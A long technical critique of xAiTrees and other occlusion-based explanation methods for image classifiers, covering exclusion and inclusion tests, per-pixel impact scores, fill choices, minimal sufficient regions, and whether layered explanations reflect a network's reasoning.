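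A method that selects the entire picture every time explains nothing, yet it would beat LIME on both tests. In the inclusion test it hides nothing, so the label never changes and the method scores 0%. In the exclusion test it hides everything, and the network gives every blank picture the same label. If half the photographs show cats, this changes the class of about half of them, so the method scores about 50%.

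Only 10 of the 120 configurations got above 50% on VGG-16, and only one did on ResNet18. Those results deserve some credit, because blank pictures can't produce them. Blanking changes the prediction from cat to dog or from dog to cat, depending on the network's default, but never both. To reach 63%, hiding the regions must have changed some predictions in both directions, so what remained visible, or the holes themselves, must have pointed towards the wrong class.

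The CIFAR-10 figures have a different problem, which is that hiding almost all of an image changes too few labels. The CIFAR-10 test set has ten classes of equal size, so blanking every picture should change about 90% of the labels, but Grad-CAM hid nearly everything and changed only 47%. The inclusion test shows the same limit. One configuration (the binary partition tree on visible edges with CaOC and a minimum of 64 pixels) selected regions whose removal lowered VGG-16's output in just 4% of images, so it was probably selecting almost nothing. Showing only those regions should have been close to showing a blank picture, but the label changed in only 47% of images. The paper doesn't explain this limit, and without an explanation, the best CIFAR-10 exclusion results, between 41% and 51%, are hard to tell apart from the effect of hiding the whole image.

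### Effect per hidden pixel

To catch methods that win by hiding too much, Rodrigues and colleagues introduced the Pixel Impact Rate, or PIR. For a hidden set of pixels $M$ and the original class $c$, it is the change in the class's output divided by the number of hidden pixels:

$$\text{PIR}(M) = \frac{\text{out}_c - \text{out}_c^{\,M\ \text{hidden}}}{|M|}$$

The next table gives the average PIR on Cat vs. Dog with VGG-16, multiplied by 1,000 to make it readable. The standard deviation shows how much PIR varies between photographs.

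| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4.60 | 4.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Ms-IV | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Watershed by area, visible edges | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Watershed by area, Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Binary partition tree, visible edges | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Binary partition tree, Guided Backpropagation | 0.86 | 16.0 |
| Binary partition tree, Guided Backpropagation, with CaOC | 5.23 | 35.9 |

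All four baselines beat the three xAiTrees configurations in the middle of the table, as well as the CaOC versions of those three, which are not shown. The winner of the exclusion test, with an average of 0.86, ranks below Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude from PIR that their configurations are distinctly good at keeping regions specific, but on Cat vs. Dog the table supports this for at most one or two of them.

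Even the top score, an average of 5.23, is uncertain. The standard deviation is almost seven times the average, which over 512 photographs gives a standard error of about 1.6, so the true average could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8. Occlusion scored 4.60, with a standard error of about 0.2, so the data don't show which of the two is better.

A spread that large suggests that a few tiny masks dominate the average. For example, a photograph with a 10-pixel mask and a drop of 5 in the output would have a PIR of 500 on the table's scale. It alone would add almost 1.0 to the average of 512 photographs, more than the exclusion winner's entire average of 0.86. Dividing the total drop by the total number of hidden pixels, or reporting the median, would prevent this.

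xAiTrees does better per pixel on CIFAR-10. With VGG-16, the watershed by area on visible edges averages 60.5 on the same scale, against 10.9 for Occlusion and 1.4 for LIME, and with 10,000 images the standard error is only about 5. The standard deviation is 505, though, so tiny masks may be behind this lead too.

The paper doesn't report the areas of the selected regions, but PIR gives a rough idea of them. Occlusion's effect per pixel is about 20 times that of the binary partition tree on visible edges, yet Occlusion changed the class in only 5% of photographs, compared with 51% for the tree. If the tree's selections lowered the output by at least as much as Occlusion's did, they must have covered something like 20 times as many pixels. This is approximate because an average of ratios can differ from the ratio of averages. The tree's 46-point lead on the exclusion test would be weak evidence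 of better regions if the tree hid 20% of the picture and Occlusion hid 1%.

PIR can't correct for the exclusion test's bias toward large masks, because PIR is biased toward small ones. A method that hid one well-chosen pixel and lowered the output by 0.01 would score 10 on the table's scale, twice the best average, without changing a label. PIR can also give the same score to results that deserve very different judgments. A tree average of 0.23 could mean a drop of 2.8 from hiding a quarter of the picture or a drop of 11.3 from hiding all of it.

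The straightforward solution is to compare methods at equal area. XRAI makes this easy because it can select any requested share of the image. For each photograph, a researcher could measure the area that xAiTrees selects, have XRAI select an equal area, and run both tests on both selections.

The 63% and the 4% come from the 2024 version, which doesn't include XRAI as a baseline, so we can't tell from the large lead over LIME whether xAiTrees would beat XRAI. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Rodrigues and colleagues describe their method as "surpassing traditional xAI methods", but the only other methods they name there are Integrated Gradients and LIME.

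### Choosing by occlusion and testing by occlusion

xAiTrees looks for regions that change the output when they disappear. The exclusion test then makes them disappear and checks whether the output changes. If the selection consists of a single region, the test repeats a measurement that the method has already made, and the only news is whether the change was large enough to switch the class.

The results fit this worry. The main comparison changes only the score in each of 16 cases, which cover four combinations of tree and edge weights, two networks and two image collections. In all 16, the plain occlusion score led to more class changes than CaOC. The plain score may find better regions, but it is also the score most similar to the test. CaOC counts places in a ranking, so it can reward a change in output that is far too small to switch a class.

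However, circularity alone isn't enough to score well. The Occlusion baseline chooses pixels in much the same way, but it changed the class in only 5% of photographs. The inclusion test is also less circular than the exclusion test, because xAiTrees never shows the network a region by itself while choosing. It is therefore more surprising if few images lose their label in the inclusion test, at least when the selection is small.

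The exclusion test directly shows whether the label would change if a region were grey, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the method used a similar test to choose the region. The similarity becomes a problem when someone uses the result as evidence that xAiTrees is more faithful than Grad-CAM, which was never designed to predict the effect of hiding regions. A program that searched directly for the mask most likely to change the class would do better still on this test, even if it produced the odd patterns that Fong and colleagues use smooth masks to avoid.

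### Pictures the network has never seen

Hiding part of a photograph removes information, but it also produces a picture unlike any the network was trained on. Few photographs of cats, for example, have a flat grey patch in the middle. If the predicted label then changes, the cause may be the missing information, the patch, or both.

The outline of the patch is a particular problem for methods whose regions follow visible edges. Hiding a cat along its outline leaves a cat-shaped hole, and a network that is sensitive to shape may still label the image "cat". The exclusion test would then suggest that the cat was unnecessary. The same effect makes the method look better in the inclusion test, because a cat-shaped window on a blank background reveals the class even if the fur inside it adds nothing. A simple check is to fill the selected region with one flat colour, so that only its shape remains,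 and see whether the label stays the same. If it does, the inclusion test has shown that the silhouette is enough, but not whether the pixels inside it matter.

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, switching the fill from grey to blur changed the results a great deal. None of the result tables in the 2024 version of xAiTrees varies the fill, so they don't show how many of the class changes would still occur with a different one.

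Any fill used to replace a removed region can itself affect the network's output. Networks may associate black with night or dark fur, and blur preserves the rough layout of the scene. A generative model can paint in a plausible background, but it may also add new evidence. For example, it might replace a dish on a kitchen counter with a cup, and the cup's effect on the network's output would then be included in the dish's score.

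Retraining the network on pictures with the same regions hidden would make the holes familiar, but it would also produce a different network, which may learn to rely on whatever remains visible. If every cat in the collection sits on a cushion, a network retrained with the cats hidden can learn to identify the cat pictures by their cushions. Its accuracy would stay high, so the cats would look unimportant even if the original network had relied only on them.

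An approach that takes less computation keeps the network and hides the regions in both orders. The researcher hides them from most to least important and tracks the probability of the class, which should fall quickly. They then repeat the test from least to most important, and the probability should stay high. The gap between the two curves is called the symmetric relevance gain. The table gives an invented example of the same ranking tested with two fills, showing the probability of the class as more of the picture is hidden.

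| Fill and order | 20% hidden | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, most important first | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Blur, least important first | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Black, most important first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Black, least important first | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The ranking is about equally good under blur and black, since the gap between the two orders is 0.39 with blur and 0.38 with black. Hiding the most important regions first, without the comparison to the other order, would make the explanation look much better under black, where the average falls to 0.28 instead of 0.43, because black lowers the probability wherever it is placed. The subtraction works here because the fill lowers the probability by a similar amount in both orders. It would work less well if the effect of the fill depended on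 its location, for example if a black patch on a cat's face looked like a dog's nose.

### One cut-off or all of them

The 25% cut-off tests only one level of the layered explanation and leaves out the most selective picture, which is usually the one viewers remember.

Suppose a researcher has two methods select the same share of each photograph, then records how often the classifier gives the same label when it sees only the selected regions. If the researcher tests only one share, the choice of share can also determine which method looks better.

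| Area shown | Method A keeps the label | Method B keeps the label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 30% |
| 10% | 62% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 95% |

A leads by 12 points at 10% of the area and B leads by 12 points at 20%, so the inventor of either method could publish a true and favourable result by reporting only the row where that method leads.

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced Performance Information Curves together with XRAI to avoid having to choose a single level of selectivity. The test starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in order of importance. At each step it records the network's performance and estimates the information in the picture from its compressed file size. One version of the curve plots accuracy over many images, and another plots the probability of the class relative to its probability for the intact photograph. The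 area under the curve summarizes performance across all the steps. By this measure, XRAI did better than the other saliency methods they tried on ImageNet.

File size is a sensible alternative to area because some pixels carry more information than others. Restoring a patch of clear sky adds a lot of area but almost no information, so it barely counts against a method on the curve. But file size also favors compact regions, because scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background compress much worse than a compact patch of the same area. Methods that select regions therefore start with an advantage over methods that select separate pixels, regardless of which describes the network better.

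This curve measures only inclusion. Two methods could have the same curve even if only one of them selects regions that the network needs. Reducing each curve to one number also hides where the curves cross. Methods A and B average 66% and 64% over the four rows of the example, so they look about equally good, although A is much better for small selections and B for large ones.

Other comparisons use many thresholds but score each picture by how well it overlaps an object that people have outlined. This removes the bias of a single threshold, but this overlap is still closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

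### Checking a layered explanation level by level

An average over 512 photographs doesn't show whether the regions in a particular explanation matter to the model. Even with the best configuration, hiding the regions changed the class in only 63% of photographs, and a viewer can't tell whether a given photograph is one of them. Checking a single level directly takes two runs of the classifier, one with the level's regions hidden and one with everything else hidden. The following procedure adds the controls needed to interpret the two results.

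1. Choose the levels and the settings before looking at the pictures, and record the share of the image that each level keeps.
2. Run the exclusion and inclusion tests at every level. Record the predicted class and the output for the original class, with its sign, so that evidence against the label doesn't pass for evidence in favour of it.
3. Repeat both tests with about 20 random masks of the same area. The masks should have similar shapes, since a compact patch and a scatter of dots do different damage. Masks borrowed from the explanations of other photographs work well if a program adjusts their size.
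4. Repeat the tests with a second fill, first with the same regions and then with regions that the method has scored again using the new fill.
5. Build the explanation again from a different segmentation, and compare the two at levels of equal area.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so randomly placed masks will often cover background and make the explanation look better than it is. A few masks in the centre are therefore worth including. If a plain disc in the middle of the picture changes the label as reliably as the selected regions do, the explanation shows little more than where subjects usually appear.

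In an invented case, a network labels a kitchen photograph "dishwasher", and the layered explanation has three levels.

| Level | Area kept | Label when the regions are hidden | Random masks that change the label | Label when only the regions are shown | Random masks that keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sink and dish | 34% | Changes | 13 of 20 | Stays | 6 of 20 |
| Sink and dish | 14% | Changes | 0 of 20 | Stays | 1 of 20 |
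| Dish | 2% | Stays | 0 of 20 | Changes | 0 of 20 |

The first level passes both tests, but its exclusion result is weak evidence because hiding a third of the picture changes the label most of the time, wherever the mask is placed. The second level has the best support because hiding the sink and the dish changes the label, while none of the 20 random masks does. If the selected mask were no different from the random ones, the chance of it being the only one of the 21 to succeed would be about 1 in 21. The dish alone fails both tests, even though it has the highest total and appears in the final picture.

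Checking this example takes 252 runs of the classifier (three levels × two tests × 21 masks × two fills). A second segmentation doubles this number and adds the runs needed to score its regions. xAiTrees already needs a hundred runs or more to score its regions, so the checks are practical for a photograph that somebody cares about. For a large collection, 20 random masks per level may be too many, but one or two per photograph would still give a reliable average across the collection.

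If covering the sink and dish with grey changes the label but blurring them does not, the grey patch itself may have caused the change, or the blur may have left enough of the sink for the network to recognise. A third fill that hides the sink completely without a hard grey border could help to distinguish between these explanations. If scoring the regions again with blur puts the cat first, the order of the levels depends on the fill, and the report on the photograph should show both orders.

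The second segmentation matters at least as much, since changing only the tree can halve the share of class changes, as it did for the plain-gradient maps on VGG-16. If one tree ends with the dish and another with the tap above it, both regions can pass the tests for their own level, and the way the pixels were merged determines which one is selected.

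## Is the last remaining region the reason for the decision?

The final picture in a layered explanation suggests a simple argument: every other region has dropped out, so the one that remains must be the reason for the label. In the dishwasher photograph, that region is the cat's dish. But the argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- The dish has the highest score on the method's own measure.
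- The dish is sufficient, so the network would still answer "dishwasher" if nothing else were visible.
- The network relied on the dish when it classified this photograph.

The picture supports only the claim about the score. An inclusion test, which hides almost all of the photograph, can check whether the region is sufficient for the decision. Showing that the network relies on the region when it classifies the complete photograph is harder, because the test gives the network a different image.

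*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labelled "racket". Three small regions were each sufficient for the label. Two include part of the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. The third is part of the player's shorts and has a confidence of 0.25. The researchers rightly call this concerning, since a network that labels shorts as a racket will make mistakes. But the shorts may have had no influence on the label of the full photograph. Suppose a network scores "racket" by the strongest single piece of evidence in the picture, and the racket provides 6 and the shorts 4. The shorts alone give a score of 4, which may beat every other class. In the full photograph, the score is 6 whether or not the shorts are visible.

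A sufficient region can also leave out evidence that mattered. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) examined a photograph of a seashore that a network had labelled "shopping cart", apparently because a fence on the coast looked like one. The network's confidence in that label was 52% when it was given only the fence, and more than 83% when it was given the fence and its reflection. Someone who looked only at the smallest sufficient region would not learn that the reflection contributed. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) acknowledges that its own masks identify enough information for a prediction but not everything that contributed to it.

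### Finding a minimal sufficient region

A set of pixels $S$ is minimal and sufficient if showing $S$ alone keeps the label and showing any smaller part of $S$ does not. If $f$ is the predicted label and $x_S$ is the image with everything outside $S$ masked, then

$$f(x_S) = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{S'}) \neq f(x)\ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S$$

Minimal does not mean smallest. A set of 400 pixels can be minimal even if a set of 100 elsewhere in the image also works. It isn't enough to check that removing any single pixel changes the label, because removing 50 at once might restore it. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that checking a candidate is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program, ReX, therefore looks for an approximate answer:

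1. It cuts the image into four rectangles at random and runs the classifier with every combination of them hidden.
2. It gives each rectangle a number called its responsibility, which reflects how much the label depends on it.
3. It cuts the rectangles with high responsibility into four again, and continues until the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all four are equally responsible.
4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results into a ranking of pixels.
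5. It reveals pixels in that order on a masked image and stops as soon as the original label returns.

The responsibility of a rectangle is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the label. In a photograph with two cats in different rectangles, hiding the left cat changes the label only once the right cat is hidden, so each cat gets ½. A plain occlusion score would be almost zero for both. The paper also defines responsibility as one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the rectangle, which can give a different value. Under this definition, each cat gets 1. If the label requires both a face in one rectangle and a body in another, each gets ½ under this definition but 1 under the formula. The choice of definition affects the order in which ReX reveals pixels, but the resulting set is sufficient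 either way, because ReX has checked it on the network. It may not be minimal, since some pixels revealed early may be unnecessary.

In the paper's opening example, ReX finds that less than 1% of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug". In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 500 pixels at most, so xAiTrees with a minimum region size of 500 could not have shown that area by itself. Chockler and colleagues put the average size of such an area at 3% to 5% of the image. Their tables give roughly that range for the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but 14% to 22% for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

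If the network gives a fully masked picture the same label as the photograph, the empty set of regions is sufficient, and under this definition it is the only explanation. This is common when there are few classes. For a network that sorts cats from dogs, the explanation is empty for about half of the photographs in a balanced collection.

SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, learns a mask by gradual adjustment. Each pixel has a visibility between 0 and 1, and a budget $\alpha$ limits the average. The method minimises

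$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of a class, and $\tilde{x}$ is the masked picture. $\mathcal{A}$ applies random changes such as cropping and recolouring, so that the mask can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. The second term penalises large masks. The fill is a blend of a blurred copy of the photograph and a heavily distorted copy of it, so $\tilde{x}$ always contains more of the scene than the selected pixels.

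How much the fill matters varies between photographs. For a masked picture of a carousel, the network gave the class a probability of 0.97 whether the fill was grey or blurred. For a coucal, a bird, the probability was 0.26 with grey and 1.00 with blur. *What Pixels Are Enough?* therefore describes its regions as sufficient only together with the fill. A useful control would be to test the network on the fully blurred photograph. If it already recognises the bird there, the sharp region has added little.

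### Recognising an image from 51 pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, extended the idea of the last remaining region to individual pixels. Starting from a complete CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its label, until only 5% remained, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet they kept 10%, and used gradients to hide 100 pixels at each step.

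The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for new networks trained and tested only on the reduced images.

| Network and share kept | Full images | Last survivors | Random pixels | New network, last survivors | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
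| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Four people classified 100 of the reduced CIFAR-10 images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with half of the pixels visible, they reached only 68.2%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. In their ImageNet examples, the pixels sufficient for "pizza" followed the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

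These pixels are scattered, so xAiTrees could not display them. If a network depended on 51 scattered pixels, xAiTrees with a tree that follows visible edges would still show a tidy last region, perhaps the outline of a dish.

### Real cues or products of the mask?

Some cues that look like nonsense do predict the label. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. The rulers predicted the diagnosis in that collection, and an explanation that highlighted one would have been correct. Similarly, photographs of giant pandas often contain bamboo.

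Carter and colleagues argue that their scattered pixels are cues of this kind. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on the surviving pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on full images. If the pixels reflected only a quirk of one network, other networks should have learned nothing from them.

This argument has a problem, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the label. The original network saw the complete image, and the procedure kept the pixels that best supported its prediction. If the kept pixels tended to lie on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could learn the label from their positions and ignore their colours. One result in the appendix is hard to explain in any other way. A ResNet20 trained on the 5% of each image selected using a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, while a ResNet20 trained on full images reaches only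 92.5%. The higher figure almost matches the ResNet18's own accuracy. So the new networks were probably recovering the first network's answers, at least in part. A direct check would be to train a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted white.

Random pixels can't leak the label in this way, but new networks still reached 50% to 54% accuracy with them on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on ImageNet with Inception v3. Very sparse pixels therefore contain real information. On ImageNet, accuracy with the surviving pixels is only 7 to 10 points higher than with random ones, a more modest gain than the headline figures suggest.

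Other evidence suggests that the masking may explain the classifications. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's reduced images correctly, compared with 94.8% for the first. Carter and colleagues conclude that a flexible network can learn many different patterns from the same data. Another possibility is that networks behave erratically on pictures that are 95% blank, and the search found pixels that exploit the behaviour of one network. The search tested many combinations, because hiding 1,024 pixels one at a time, and trying every remaining pixel at each step, takes about 525,000 runs per image. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) warns that this kind of exploitation can happen whenever a program optimises an input without constraints.

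Later work suggests that the fill explains much of the failure to transfer. *What Pixels Are Enough?* kept 10% of the pixels and estimated the rest from their visible neighbours, a fill chosen partly to keep masks from leaking the label. Masks made for a vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 54% on a ConvNeXt, not far below the 59% on the transformer itself. But a random scatter of pixels gave 44% on the ConvNeXt, because neighbouring pixels are similar enough for the fill to reconstruct much of the picture. When Carter and colleagues used a constant fill, their ImageNet networks were less than 1% accurate on random pixels.

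When Carter and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pixels in every image during training and testing, the networks needed larger sufficient sets, and their accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images rose by about 5 to 6 points. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt spurious cues. The networks had also become used to gaps, so some of the tiny sets found earlier may have worked only because the gaps were unfamiliar. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

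### How many regions are enough on their own?

Even if a region is sufficient for good reasons, other regions may be sufficient too. Shitole and colleagues measured how common this is on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into 49 square patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that gave the class at least 90% of its original probability. They started from the patches that an attribution map ranked highest, added one patch at a time to each candidate set, and kept the 15 best candidates at every step.

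In 80% of the images, a fifth of the area or less was sufficient. With VGG as the classifier, the search found an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per image when no two could share a patch, and 4.51 when two could share one patch (rounded in the paper to 2 and 5). Those averages are hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, in which 79% of images have only one separate region, 15% have two and 3% have three or four. That gives an average of about 1.2, with about 18% of images having more than one. A narrower search that kept 3 candidates found fewer regions, so a wider search might find more, and both counts could be too low.

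MULTEX, the program that found the tennis shorts, searches for several explanations in a ranking like the one ReX makes. Chockler and colleagues reported in 2023 that it consistently finds more regions than the method of Shitole and colleagues. They also criticised that method as too permissive, because a region can pass without making the class the network's top choice. This can happen when the class's original probability was low. If it was 0.30, a region could pass with 0.27 while another class scored higher. But if it was 0.56 or more, 90% of it is over a half, so no other class can score higher. For those photographs, the rule of Shitole and colleagues is stricter than MULTEX's, which by default accepts a region that makes the class the top choice even at a low probability, such as the shorts at 0.25.

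The ReX paper shows a photograph with four separate regions that are each sufficient for the label "starfish". It also shows two explanations for the label "bus" from the same ranking. One is the area around the rear tyre. The other is the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one, from which Chockler and colleagues infer that the front tyre isn't quite enough by itself.

The most selective level of a layered explanation hides these alternatives. If four regions of the starfish photograph had totals of 40, 39, 39 and 38, the last picture would show only one of them. SEAMS also tends to select one or a few objects from a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. That is correct when the aim is to find the fewest pixels, but it doesn't mean the network ignored the other objects.

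The sizes of sufficient regions also depend on how each method defines them.

| Method | Condition for "sufficient" | Fill | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | The label stays the same | A fixed value | About 3% to 4% on average for convolutional networks, 14% to 22% for a vision transformer |
| SEAMS | The output stays close to the original, balanced against size | Blurred and distorted copies of the photograph | Roughly 1% to 2% on average for a class probability, over ten images |
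| Carter and colleagues | Confidence of at least 0.99 on CIFAR-10 or 0.9 on ImageNet | The average pixel value | On average, 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ImageNet |
| Shitole and colleagues | At least 90% of the original probability | Black | 20% or less in 80% of images |

A last region that covers 1% of a photograph doesn't by itself show that the network uses too little of the image. It is also unclear whether a small region suggests a misclassification. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones, but *I Am Big, You Are Little* found larger sets in misclassified images.

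### Editing out the dish

The last region is useful mainly because it gives an engineer something specific to test. Dozens of things in the dishwasher photograph could have led to the label, and the explanation ranks the dish first. The engineer can then photograph the kitchen again without the dish, or edit the dish out and leave a plain counter. Either method keeps the rest of the scene, so it comes closer to testing whether the network relies on the dish than showing it a dish on a blank background does. For comparison, the engineer should also remove something else of about the same size, such as a cloth.

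| After removing the dish | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The label changes, but removing the cloth leaves it the same | The network relied on the dish in this photograph |
| The label stays, but the score for "dishwasher" falls clearly | The dish contributed, and the rest of the scene was enough without it |
| The label and the score hardly change | The dish had little influence, or something else provides the same evidence |

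In the last case, the engineer can remove the sink alone, then both objects together. If the label changes only when both are gone, either object was enough to keep the label in that scene, and the final picture made the dish look more important than it was.

Even a clear result for the dish applies only to one photograph. To find out whether the network generally relies on dishes to identify dishwashers, the engineer can add the dish to photographs of other rooms and count how often the label changes to "dishwasher". The engineer can test the tennis player's shorts in a similar way, using photographs of people who wear similar shorts and have no racket nearby. If the dish does change labels in other rooms, adding photographs of closed or empty dishwashers to the training data might reduce the network's reliance on dishes.

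## Can the levels be read as steps in the model's reasoning?

The order of the layered pictures comes from the threshold. In the 2024 version of their paper, Rodrigues and colleagues nevertheless read it as a sequence of steps, writing that the network turned to the cat's dish "after having focused on the sink". Editing the dish out of a kitchen photograph can show that the network relied on it, but not at what point in the computation.

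### Where the order comes from

The network finishes running before a viewer sees the first level. The program runs it once on the intact photograph and once for each hidden region, and each run goes through every layer. The program then processes and sorts the scores. The levels would be the same whether it hid the dish first and the sink last or hid them at the same time on two computers.

Within a single run, a convolutional network such as VGG-16 applies each layer to the whole picture, so the sink and the dish pass through the layers together rather than one after the other. xAiTrees records nothing at these layers. Guided Backpropagation, one source of its model-based trees, sends a signal back through all the layers, but the program keeps only the map that arrives at the pixels.

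If anything, the early, coarse levels correspond to the network's deeper layers, not its early ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2014 which found that early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. The network builds up from small details, whereas the levels narrow from a whole scene to a small patch.

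Hiding regions can't recover the order of the computation even in a very simple case. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of evidence in two regions, and suppose the output is the larger of the two. Two networks could compute it like this:

$$a + \text{ReLU}(b-a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the first network starts with 5 and adds nothing, and the second starts with 3 and adds 2. They use the regions in opposite orders but give the same output for every picture, whether or not any regions are hidden. So their scores and levels must be identical on a tree that follows visible edges.

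Sarpong and Commey list this property among the axioms for attribution methods as implementation invariance, which requires that models computing the same function receive the same attributions. This requirement is reasonable for a description of inputs and outputs, but such a description can't show which implementation the network uses.

The 2026 version is worded more carefully. Its title and abstract no longer use the word "reasoning", which appeared three times in the 2024 abstract. The new abstract claims to give a better understanding of "predictive behavior", which occlusion scores can provide. But it still claims fidelity to the model's "decision-making process", which is too strong if "process" means the computation inside the network.

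### Backups and combinations

The order can mislead even someone who treats it only as a ranking of importance. Suppose a kitchen photograph has three regions: two taps, $a$ and $b$, and a dish, $c$. Each has the value 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. One hypothetical classifier needs only one tap and scores "dishwasher" as $6\cdot\max(a,b)+3c$. Another needs both taps and scores it as $6ab+3c$.

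| Regions hidden | One tap is enough | Both taps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Tap a | 9 | 3 |
| Tap b | 9 | 3 |
| Dish | 6 | 6 |
| Both taps | 3 | 3 |
| One tap and the dish | 6 | 0 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the dish lowers the first classifier's score by 3 points, while hiding either tap alone doesn't change it. The dish therefore ranks above each tap, even though hiding both taps together lowers the score by 6. The formula just adds the two terms, so it has no step in which the network considers the taps and then settles on the dish, although a viewer might describe it that way.

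A tree shows the joint effect of the taps only if it has a region made up of both taps. Three regions can merge in three ways. For simplicity, the program applies the threshold in the next table directly to the occlusion scores, without xAiTrees's summation, and ignores the region that covers the whole image.

| First merge | Score of the merged region | Last picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tap a with tap b | 6 | Both taps |
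| Tap b with the dish | 3 | Tap b and the dish |
| Tap a with the dish | 3 | Tap a and the dish |

The classifier and the photograph are the same in all three rows. In the second row, tap b stays visible only because it shares a region with the dish.

With the second classifier, each tap scores 6 and the dish scores 3, but each tap scores that high only because the other is visible. Suppose tap a also adds half a point by itself, and the tiles around each tap count slightly against the label. Larger regions around the taps can then score lower than the taps themselves, and a threshold between 6 and 6.5 leaves only tap a, without the other tap that most of its score depends on. Tap a shown alone would give an output of 0.5, while the dish alone would give 3.

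The two cases differ in how the drop from hiding both regions compares with the drops from hiding each one:

$$\text{drop}(a \cup b) - \text{drop}(a) - \text{drop}(b)$$

This is 6 − 0 − 0 = 6 for the first classifier, where the taps back each other up, and 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 for the second, where both are needed. Measuring it for every pair would take many classifier runs, since 100 regions form 4,950 pairs, and groups of three or more regions can also back each other up. But xAiTrees already has the necessary outputs wherever two regions merge and both are above the minimum size. It could mark those merges as backups or combinations without running the classifier again, as long as it kept the sign of each change.

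*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some theoretical support for scoring groups. It shows that attributions with one number per feature can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions for groups can. The second classifier roughly illustrates the problem. The closest fit to $6ab$ with a separate number for each tap is $3a+3b-1.5$, which is wrong by 1.5 for every combination of visible and hidden taps. A single number for the pair fits exactly. A segmentation tree has this advantage over separate patches, but only for the groups it contains.

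### Explaining a network with random weights

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the top layer down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, but these networks did no better than chance on new images.

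Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially under these tests. Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the weights were randomised. With Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions disappeared almost at once.

All of these methods use gradients, so the results apply mainly to xAiTrees' model-based trees. Three of the four attribution maps that xAiTrees can use for borders failed or gave a mixed result, so the doubt about trees built on Guided Backpropagation also applies in part to trees built on Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient.

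The occlusion scores are less exposed to this problem, because they come from the network's outputs, which random weights would change. Other methods that hide parts of an image have generally passed tests that randomize the network's weights. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method in the comparison passed, although the test used a simple network and synthetic images.

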